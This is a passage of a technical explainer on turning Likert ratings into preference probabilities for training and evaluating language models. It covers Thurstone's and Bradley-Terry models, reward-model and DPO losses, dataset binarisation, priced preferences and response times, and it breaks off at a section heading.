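# Converting Likert ratings into preference intensities with psychometric scaling

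## What is converted, and where AI training and evaluation need it

A Likert rating is a number or phrase that a rater picks from a short ordered list, such as 1 to 5, or "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who described the technique in 1932 as a way to measure attitudes. Developers of AI language models now collect very large numbers of such ratings, from people and from other models, to grade models' responses to prompts. But many of the methods that then train and rank the models use the probability that a rater choosing between two responses would pick the first. Psychometric scaling, the part of psychology that turns judgments into measurements, provides ways to convert the ratings into these probabilities.

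Suppose a rater scores two responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, giving response A a 5 and response B a 3. Five simple methods for converting these ratings into the probability that the rater would choose A over B give five different answers.

| Conversion | Calculation | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points | 5 / (5 + 3) | 0.63 |
| Difference over the range | ½ + ½ · (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) | 0.75 |
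| Logistic curve of the raw difference | σ(5 − 3) | 0.88 |
| Normal curve, unit noise in each response | Φ((5 − 3)/√2) | 0.92 |
| Winner takes all | 5 > 3 | 1 |

The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its use here comes from L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a rater's impression of each response varies from one occasion to the next and the rater picks whichever seems better at the time. These answers differ widely, with B winning three choices in eight under share of points, about one in thirteen under the normal curve, and none under winner takes all.

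### What the digits leave open

An ordinal scale gives only the order of its categories, while an interval scale also gives the distances between them. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, even though the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. The digits 1 to 5 on a Likert scale give only an order, so a rater may reserve 5 for flawless work and use 3 and 4 almost interchangeably.

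Renumbering the categories shows what each conversion assumes. If they are numbered 0 to 4, share of points changes from 0.63 to 0.67, though the responses are the same. If they are numbered 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the logistic and normal curves both rise to almost 1. Difference over the range stays at 0.75 under both schemes because it uses only the ratio of two distances, but it assumes that the steps are equal. If the top category is really far above the rest, so that accurate numbers would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the same formula gives 0.89. Winner takes all gives the same result under any renumbering that keeps the order, but it ignores how far apart the responses are.

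A probability therefore depends on how far apart the categories are and on how large those distances are relative to the inconsistency of the rater's own choices, neither of which the digits contain.

### Rating one response, comparing two

Some projects use graded comparisons, in which the rater says which of two responses is better and by how much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both individual ratings and graded comparisons for the same pairs. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option to call them equal. The gap in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, but 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference for one response. A formula that uses only the ratings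 must assign those pairs 0.5 or drop them. Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, preferences computed from rating gaps made comparatively poor training data.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better of two or called them equal. The ratings and the direct comparisons disagreed in nearly 60% of cases for both people and the model, mostly because of ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the majority of responses a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs tied on ratings. Reversals, where the ratings favoured one response and the direct comparison favoured the other, made up 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of the model's.

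Even so, when both human verdicts had a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since the human annotators agreed with one another on only about 63% of direct comparisons. But the mismatch is still hard to reconcile with a rule that treats the higher-rated response as certain to win.

The two formats also need different statistical models. A rating places one response among cut points on a quality scale, while a graded comparison places the *difference* between two responses among its own cut points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach to model labels running from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". A label of "slightly better" can't be converted back into two ratings, because it fits 5 against 4, 2 against 1, or a pair of 3s.

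### Where a rating becomes a probability

**Reward models.** A reward model gives each response a number, its reward, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that earn high rewards. To learn the rewards from comparisons, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Only their difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the winner and l the loser. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2. The formula has the same form as the logistic conversion in the table, but the model learns its rewards from data, whereas the conversion in the table uses the rating digits directly.

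Recording only the winner of each pair does no harm when raters actually choose between A and B. If they pick A in 88 of 100 pairs like the example, the other 12 appear in the data as wins for B, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 2. But if the winner is computed from ratings of 5 and 3, A wins every time, so the data contain no wins for B and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

**Soft labels.** Instead of "A won", a developer can give the model a target probability p. The loss becomes

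−p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

and it is smallest when the reward gap equals log(p/(1 − p)). For the example pair, share of points asks for a gap of 0.51, difference over the range 1.10, the logistic curve 2.00 and the normal curve 2.46. Winner takes all asks for a gap with no upper limit. Developers often pick p by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a scheme for graded comparisons that runs from 0.95 for the strongest label to 0.65 for the weakest, and they call such assignments arbitrary. Other losses carry the strength of a preference as a margin or a weight.

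**DPO.** Direct Preference Optimization does away with the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It computes

P(A over B) = σ( β · [ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ] )

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response A, and π_ref(A) the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the winner beats the loser. The coefficient β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, set it to 0.1 for a small chat model; Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, chose 0.5 for a family of Japanese models. To reach a probability of 0.88, the bracketed term has to climb to 20 with the first setting and only to 4 with the second. So β is a property of the training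 run. It does not measure how reliably raters choose, and the rating has already done its work by the time β appears, in deciding which response counts as the winner.

**AI judges.** An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. Tunstall and colleagues used two early tests that rely on AI judges: MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which reports how often a model's responses beat those of a fixed baseline. A judge that compares pairs may return only a winner, or it may also have the option of a tie, "unclear" or several grades of preference, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out. Judges can also be trained on preferences. *FairJudge* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of judgments, with a stronger judge supplying the preferred one.

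Some evaluations also combine rating and comparison formats. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) prompts a judge for two scores on one line, then converts them into a win rate, which estimates a preference probability averaged over many prompts. If the higher score counts as a win, the conversion discards the size of the difference, so 5 against 3 counts the same as 5 against 4.

**Elo leaderboards.** The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player or model a rating R. The expected result for A against B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with one unit of reward worth about 174 Elo points. After each match, the system adjusts both ratings to bring the expected result closer to the actual one, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The LMSYS Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of 2023, directly used the public's votes on randomly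 paired, anonymous models as match results.

A leaderboard built from separate ratings has no head-to-head votes, so its builders must decide how to convert a pair of ratings, such as 5 and 3, into a match result. If model A got a 5 and model B got a 3 on every prompt, A would lead by 89 Elo points under share of points, 191 under difference over the range, 347 under the logistic curve and 427 under the normal curve. Under winner takes all, the gap would grow without limit.

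### Datasets that reduce ratings to winners

The best-known case is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which took about 64,000 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues put all four responses in one prompt to keep GPT-4's ratings consistent. For their own reward model, they averaged the four aspect scores and used the gap between two responses' averages as a margin in the loss, so the size of the gap affected training.

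The binarised version that Tunstall and colleagues made for Zephyr discards the size of the gap between scores. They labelled the response with the highest mean score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scored response, to make the data more diverse and the training task harder. Because the labels omit the scores, a pair with means of 4.75 and 2.00 reaches DPO as the same kind of example as a pair with means of 4.75 and 4.50. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly documented models, follows nearly the same method with GPT-4o as the judge. The final labels discard most of the detail in its annotations, which cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

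Developers were still doing this in the autumn of 2026. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from the model and had gpt-oss-120b score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on one set of prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2, and a safety pair only if the top score exceeded 3 and the gap was at least 1. They trained the smaller of their two models on about 155,000 pairs. The example pair would pass the safety filter, as would a pair scored 4 and 3, and both would get the same label. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar filter, with a minimum gap of 1.0 on a weighted mix of judge scores, response length and the language of the model's reasoning.

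Requiring a minimum gap between two ratings takes the size of the difference into account, but only as a pass or fail. It also treats a two-point difference as the same everywhere on the scale, so 10 against 8 passes whenever 7 against 5 does.

Binarising UltraFeedback discards the separate aspect ratings as well as the gaps between scores. *Helpful or Safe?* compares the chosen-or-rejected labels on 500 UltraFeedback pairs with the preferences of three independent scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed 45.2% of the time. Because 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, it is better evidence that the labels carry little information about safety than that they favour unsafe responses. GPT-4 did not rate safety as one of its four aspects, so changing the spacing between rating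 categories cannot recover it.

Some evidence suggests that the discarded distances matter for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model family, reports that updating the UltraFeedback recipe with a better judge and newer models to write the responses brought no gains and some losses. The team therefore deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses to widen the contrast. For other pairs, they used no judge and took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Both steps change the responses but leave the labels as coarse as before, so they do not test whether finer labels would have helped.

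## Deciding what preference intensity should mean

Someone who calls response A "much better" than response B may mean that a rater would choose A nearly every time, that A and B lie far apart on a scale of quality, or that it matters a great deal which of the two a user gets. Choice probability, distance and importance are separate quantities, and a conversion that recovers one of them can be badly wrong about another.

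*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows the problem with two examples. In one, B is identical to A except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, A gives accurate health information and B gives dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose A close to 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices treats the two differences as equally large, even though hardly anyone would call them equally important.

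### Frequent wins and large distances

Early scales for grading handwriting and children's drawings assumed that "equally often noticed differences are equal". If judges preferred drawing A to B as often as they preferred C to D, the makers of the scale set the two distances equal. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that this works only when the specimens are equally ambiguous, meaning that judges' impressions of each one vary by the same amount. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time and C beats D just as often. If impressions of C and D vary twice as much as impressions of A and B, then C and D must be twice as far apart.

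Two texts that differ only by a spelling mistake are an extreme case. Whatever a rater thinks of the content on a given day applies equally to both and cancels out, so every rater chooses the correctly spelled text even though the distance between the two is tiny. Two independently written answers could be much further apart and still divide the raters.

Even when the noise is constant, choices provide less information about distance as they approach certainty. On the logistic curve, a win rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and a win rate of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Telling these apart takes hundreds of comparisons of the same pair, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair.

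A choice probability also depends on whose choices it describes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a win rate of 50% can come from a population in which everyone is indifferent or from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse how much average utility can be lost as a result. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and picks A with probability σ(k · (u_A − u_B)), where k sets how consistently users choose. Suppose k is 10, 70% of users favour A by 0.2, and 30% favour B by 1. The majority picks A 88% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 62% of comparisons even though B's average utility is higher by 0.16.

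Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out such mistakes if each user supplies only one comparison. In the worst case, the best response has about k/2 times the average utility of the response the method selects, or five times in this example. More data per person can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

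Individuals also change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their graded comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, and they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. This small sample suggests that how strongly people say they prefer a response partly tracks how reliably they would choose it again.

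### Asking what an improvement is worth

Importance is harder to measure. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer most prefers if its only data are the winners of individual comparisons. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers can agree on both judgments but weigh the prompts differently, so that one prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Because their comparison data are identical, the algorithm returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they like less. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

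In the proof, each label is a fixed fact about the developer's preference. If raters instead wavered over unimportant differences but not important ones, their repeated choices would reveal importance after all. The spelling mistake is a counterexample because no rater wavers over it even though it is unimportant.

Whitfill and Slocum had labelers read a prompt with two responses, rank the better one first, and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In a variant of the question, one reference improvement had a value of 1, and labelers valued the others relative to it. The dataset mixes both kinds of answer.

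A reward model can learn from these values directly. If w is the stated value of moving from B to A, training minimises

(r_A − r_B − w)²

If a labeler values one correction at 5 and another at 1, training aims for reward gaps of 5 and 1, regardless of how consistently people would choose in either case, because the formula contains no probability. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with accurate values for every pair, choosing the model with the highest total reward selects the one the developer prefers.

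Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such values for pairs from Chatbot Arena and a public Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. One pair with a high value (6.34) consisted of a full answer about data structures and a response that was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. A pair with a low value (0.13) consisted of two acceptable explanations of the phrase "nuclear family".

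To check that the prices were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on the winners alone, then compared each model's reward gaps with held-out prices. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on prices. The prices therefore contain a learnable pattern that training on winners does not reproduce. But the test favours the model trained on prices, because only that model was trained to match their scale. A model trained on winners could rank every improvement correctly by value and still have a large error because its gaps were too large.

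Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker argument against Bradley-Terry, which is that the prices, pooled across labelers, cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would. Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated choices between the *same* two responses, and doesn't specify how the distances vary from one pair to the next.

### What the prices assume

Whitfill and Slocum report better fine-tuned models from this data, but the prices measure importance only under several assumptions. One is that utility is linear in money, so that a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. This is reasonable for small sums but less plausible for the cases that motivate the method, such as a fatal dosage, because a labeler's savings limit what they could pay to avoid the harm, however severe it is.

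The labelers also never had to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the exaggeration would cancel out anyway, because only the ratios between prices matter, but it would not cancel out if it grew with the stakes.

Labelers may also not have a price in mind at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues the task offers. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, close to the 63% that Bansal and colleagues found for ordinary direct comparisons.

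To combine labelers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but also real differences in what the labelers saw. If one labeler drew mostly medical questions and another mostly poems, the division would make their typical prices equal and erase the contrast that the prices should capture. No two labelers priced the same pair in the training data, so only the small shared set could reveal this problem.

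It is also unclear whose preference the prices express. In the theory, the preference belongs to a single developer, so Whitfill and Slocum don't have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. But labelers are asked what they themselves would pay. A labeler gains nothing from sound medical advice given to a stranger, so the price reflects the stakes only if the labeler imagines being that stranger.

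### What scaled ratings can supply

Whitfill and Slocum reject Likert ratings because a response rated 1 is not meaningfully five times worse than a response rated 5. This is true of the raw digits, but trading off improvements only requires meaningful ratios between *differences* in ratings, which any interval scale provides. Another of their theorems implies that an interval scale is enough, because multiplying all rewards by one positive number, or adding a constant to every reward on a given prompt, leaves the preferred model unchanged. Psychometric scaling aims to produce an interval scale by estimating the distances between the categories instead of reading them off the digits.

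Scaled ratings can even distinguish cases that look the same in direct choices. A rater might give the misspelt text a 4 and the clean version a 5, but give the dangerous advice a 1 and the accurate information a 5. This works only if the rater applies the same standard to all prompts. Many raters will instead judge each response against what its prompt asked for, and then a gap between 3 and 5 on a limerick gets the same distance as that gap on a question about drug doses. The theorem allows the constant to differ between prompts but not the multiplier, and quality ratings don't determine the multiplier. The bottom category is also a problem, since a useless answer and a lethal one may both get a 1.

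A project that needs importance should therefore ask about it, for example with a separate rating of how much harm or benefit depends on the answer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests a simpler option. It argues that reporting numerical values is hard, that calling a preference "strong" or "weak" is often easier, and that many datasets already include such labels. It takes "strong" to mean that the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. The labels then give coarse information about importance if raters apply the same threshold to every prompt.

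### Response time as a sign of strength

The time a rater takes to choose costs almost nothing to record. Psychologists took an interest in it early: Cattell, in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, built on experiments from his student days in Leipzig, where he had timed people estimating the lengths of lines. Current work mostly uses the drift-diffusion model. In this model a rater accumulates evidence about the two responses, and the running total drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the reward difference r, with random fluctuations on top. The rater chooses as soon as the total reaches +a (for A) or −a (for B). Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two results that follow:

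P(A over B) = σ(2a · r)

average decision time = a · tanh(a · r) / r

Here tanh is another S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1. With a = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Reward difference r | Probability of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

Between r = 2 and r = 4, the probability rises by less than two percentage points while the decision time halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that decision times add the most information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a reward model can adapt to an unfamiliar kind of user when the examples in its prompt include both choices and decision times, but can fail to adapt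 when they include only choices.

With text, raters spend much of the recorded time reading. Sawarni and colleagues, who tested their method on images, note that the time spent taking in the options is roughly constant for images but may vary with the text in language tasks. Raters also differ in speed and caution, and they get tired.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the relative order of response times. They group comparisons that should be alike, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and rank the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger reward gaps and to keep every gap above zero, so that the chosen response scores higher. Within a group, a choice that took two seconds counts as stronger than one that took four, but isn't assumed to be twice as strong.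 Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, in principle, knowing which differences are larger is enough to determine the whole scale apart from its zero point and unit, provided the set of items is rich enough.

In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using only 61 to 83% of the data. When simulated annotators worked at different speeds and made no errors, the distances it learned had an average correlation of 0.67 with the true ones, against 0.53 for Bradley-Terry. A method that fitted the raw times without accounting for who had produced them reached only 0.23, so using response times this way was worse than ignoring them. Bradley-Terry's 0.53 also shows that a model trained only on winners can recover part of the distances by generalising across related pairs.

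Real response times did no better than random rankings when Kaufmann and colleagues used them to train reward models. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four annotations for each pair of responses, and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Bradley-Terry scored 52.6%, while ResponseRank scored 47.2% with response times and 47.7% with random rankings. Within annotators, response time had a median correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which they used as a stand-in for true preference strength. One likely reason is that the recorded times included writing justifications and filling in other ratings, so a dataset that timed only the choice might do better.

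Other signals of strength helped more. Annotators' own labels of "clear" or "slight" preference raised the score to 53.2%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and agreement among the four annotators raised it to 55.6%. But the agreement score required all four annotations of each pair, while the Bradley-Terry model trained on only one.

Even if measured perfectly, the time a rater takes to choose would be a poor guide to importance. A rater can spot a spelling mistake at once but may need several minutes to establish that medical advice is dangerous.

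### Choosing a meaning for the purpose

If the goal is to predict votes, preference intensity should mean choice probability. A leaderboard counts a win over a response with a spelling mistake the same as a win over one with a medical error, so a conversion meant to reproduce its results should too. The raters should also resemble the voters, or the conversion should correct for the difference.

For training a reward model, preference intensity should mean the distance in quality between responses. Order alone is enough to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, but training a language model usually means raising its average reward. A model that writes excellent answers and occasional terrible ones could average better or worse than one that reliably writes decent answers, depending on how far apart "excellent", "decent" and "terrible" are. Choice probabilities can supply these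 distances where the noise is stable and raters sometimes disagree. Where one response nearly always wins, the distances have to come from ratings or graded comparisons.

Preference intensity should mean importance when the goal is to trade off gains across prompts. Its unit should mean the same on every prompt, and the trade-off should account for how often each kind of prompt occurs. Importance can be expressed as prices, harm ratings or weights set by the developer. Training still makes trade-offs when importance is left out. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through an ordinary DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

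## From distance on a quality scale to the chance of being preferred

Converting a distance in quality into a choice probability requires a model of why raters are inconsistent. Thurstone proposed one in 1927, and the Bradley-Terry formula used in most reward models follows from the same idea with a different assumption about the noise in raters' judgments.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

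Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples every day for a month will not pick the same one every time. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone attributed this to the person's impression of each sample, which varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next.

For two chatbot responses, let θ_A and θ_B be their latent qualities, meaning the unobserved points on a quality scale around which impressions of A and B scatter. Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of that scatter. (With a subscript, σ is a standard deviation; σ(t) remains the logistic function.) On a given occasion the impressions are θ_A + ε_A and θ_B + ε_B, where ε_A and ε_B are normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. The rater picks A if

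(θ_A − θ_B) + (ε_A − ε_B) > 0

The left-hand side is a difference between two normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is θ_A − θ_B and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The chance that a normal variable exceeds zero is Φ of its mean divided by its standard deviation, which gives the law of comparative judgment:

P(A over B) = Φ( (θ_A − θ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

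If A lies one unit above B and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the denominator is √2 and A wins 76% of comparisons. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the errors raises this to 84%, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 72%. Thurstone explained that the correlation could be positive because a rater in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, or negative because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. He expected both effects to be small for complex material such as handwriting and was willing to set ρ to zero.

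That is less safe for two responses to one prompt, because the rater's grasp of the question affects both. In the extreme case, the misspelt copy from the previous section, ρ is close to 1, so the denominator is close to 0 and a tiny distance produces near-certainty. A correlation shared by every pair is harmless because it shrinks all the noise by the same factor. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that such a correlation cannot be detected from choices. Problems arise when a dataset mixes near-copies with independently written answers, because the correlation then differs between pairs.

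When a single rater makes all the judgments, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing makes that rater's impressions normally distributed, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. He proposed checking that different specimens lead to the same spacing. Normality becomes an assumption when the judgments come from a group in which each person judges a pair once, as in nearly all preference datasets for AI training. Thurstone thought the assumption reasonable unless the group was "split in some curious way".

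### Working backwards from win rates

The full law has too many unknowns to fit, because every pair brings its own correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, most of them simplifications. Case III sets the correlations to zero but lets each specimen have its own noise, and needs at least four specimens. Case V, now the usual version, also makes the noise equal for all specimens. With that noise as the unit, the law turns around easily:

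θ_A − θ_B = √2 · Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Equal noise means that raters' impressions of a one-line factual answer vary as much as their impressions of a poem. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal noise without an experimental test.

Suppose raters compare three responses in pairs, and the response in each row beats the one in each column at these rates:

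| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.24 | – | 0.69 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.31 | – |

A beats B at a rate of 0.76, which puts A √2 · 0.71 = 1.00 above B. B beats C at a rate of 0.69, which puts B √2 · 0.50 = 0.70 above C. If all three lie on one line, A must be 1.70 above C and should beat it Φ(1.70/√2) = 88.5% of the time, which is very close to the observed 88%. To resolve the small discrepancy, *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes a least-squares method that finds the positions whose differences come closest to all the distances at once. Here it puts C at 0, B at 0.69 and A at 1.67.

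Any two rates fit some set of positions, so the test depends on the third. If A had beaten C only 80% of the time, the direct distance would have been 1.19 instead of 1.70. Sampling error could explain that mismatch with 100 comparisons per pair, but not with 1,000.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives data from 303 Viennese students, who said which university they would rather visit in each of the 15 pairs of six universities. If "no preference" counts as half a vote for each university, the fitted positions are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, in standard deviations of the noise in the difference. London's predicted share against Paris is therefore Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = Φ(0.421) = 66%, and its observed share is also 66%. Across all 15 pairs, the predicted shares are within about 3.5 percentage points of the observed shares.

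Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the quality scale. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Two responses rated 5 have higher ratings than two rated 1, but in either pair a rater has little reason to prefer one response to the other.

Unanimous results give an infinite distance, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Tsukida and Gupta describe a common fix, which is to replace a count of zero with a half. Winning 20 out of 20 then becomes 19.5 out of 20 and a distance of 2.8, while 200 out of 200 becomes a distance of 4.0. These distances mostly reflect the number of comparisons collected. Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the positions that make all the observed counts most probable, so results against other responses help to place a pair with a one-sided record. But a response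 that wins every comparison still has no finite position without a penalty on extreme values or a prior assumption about how widely the qualities spread.

### Bradley-Terry from the same idea

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 without assuming noise, from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive strength v, and that P(A over B) = v_A/(v_A + v_B). With v = exp(θ), this is σ(θ_A − θ_B).

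Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions leads to the same formula if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail and approximates the largest of many independent draws from a wide range of distributions. Its cumulative curve is P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Yellott gives a proof, due to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, that treats the comparison as a matter of which of two randomly timed clocks rings first.

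A Gumbel error can be written as ε = −log T, where T is an exponential waiting time, the kind that describes how long one waits for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. The rater picks A when

θ_A − log T_A > θ_B − log T_B

which is the same as T_A/v_A < T_B/v_B. Dividing a waiting time by v gives the waiting time of a clock that rings v times as often, so A wins if its clock rings first. The chance of that is A's share of the combined rate, v_A/(v_A + v_B).

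We cannot tell from paired comparisons whether the errors are Gumbel, because the choices depend only on the difference between two errors, and Yellott found that other distributions give the same logistic difference. For choices among three or more options, however, only Gumbel errors reproduce Luce's axiom if the errors are independent and have the same distribution. Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker principle, under which someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should take coffee equally often whether the tray holds one cup of each or five identical cups of each.

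The full axiom is harder to accept when only one option has a copy. If raters split evenly between a poem and an essay, adding a duplicate of the essay should leave the poem with about half the choices, but Luce's formula reduces it to a third. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites this weakness, which economists call the red bus–blue bus problem, and says researchers keep the axiom largely because it makes the mathematics tractable. The problem matters for datasets in which raters pick the best of several sampled responses, because language models often produce near-duplicates.

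### How much the choice of curve matters

For pairs, the two models differ only in the link function, the curve that turns a distance into a probability. The ordinary logistic curve is wider than the normal one, so comparing them fairly requires rescaling it first. In *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, Camilli (1994) retraces the derivation of the constant 1.702, which minimizes the largest gap between the curves. If z is the distance divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, the logistic σ(1.702 · z) stays within 0.01 of the normal Φ(z) for every z.

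In the opening example, a rating gap of 2 gave a probability of 0.88 on the logistic curve and 0.92 on the normal curve. Nearly all of that difference came from the units. Rescaling the logistic curve raises its probability to 0.917, compared with 0.921 on the normal curve.

Going from probabilities back to distances, the curves separate at the extremes:

| Preference probability | Distance, normal curve | Distance, rescaled logistic curve |
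|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.06 |

Up to a preference probability of about 90%, the choice of curve hardly matters, but at 99.9% the logistic distance is almost a third larger. No other scaling constant would make the two curves agree throughout, because the ratio of the unscaled logistic distance to the normal distance keeps growing. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, puts this ratio at about 1.6 near the centre and 1.80 at 96%, and at 99.9% it is 2.24. Tsukida and Gupta use 1.81, which equalises the standard deviations of the two curves. Distances from different software can therefore differ by several per cent simply because the programmers chose different constants.

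Preference data can seldom show which curve is right. On the logistic curve, multiplying the odds from the three-response table gives 0.76/0.24 × 0.69/0.31 = 7.05, so A should beat C 87.6% of the time. The normal curve predicts 88.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly 5,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two rates were known exactly. Yellott mentions a large set of comparison data from 1969 that both models, and a third based on thresholds, fitted very well.

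At the extremes, careless rating is often a bigger problem than the shape of the curve. If a rater clicks at random once in 50 comparisons, no response can win more than 99% of the time. Every very large lead then looks like a distance of 2.3 on the normal curve or 2.7 on the rescaled logistic.

### Noise is the unit

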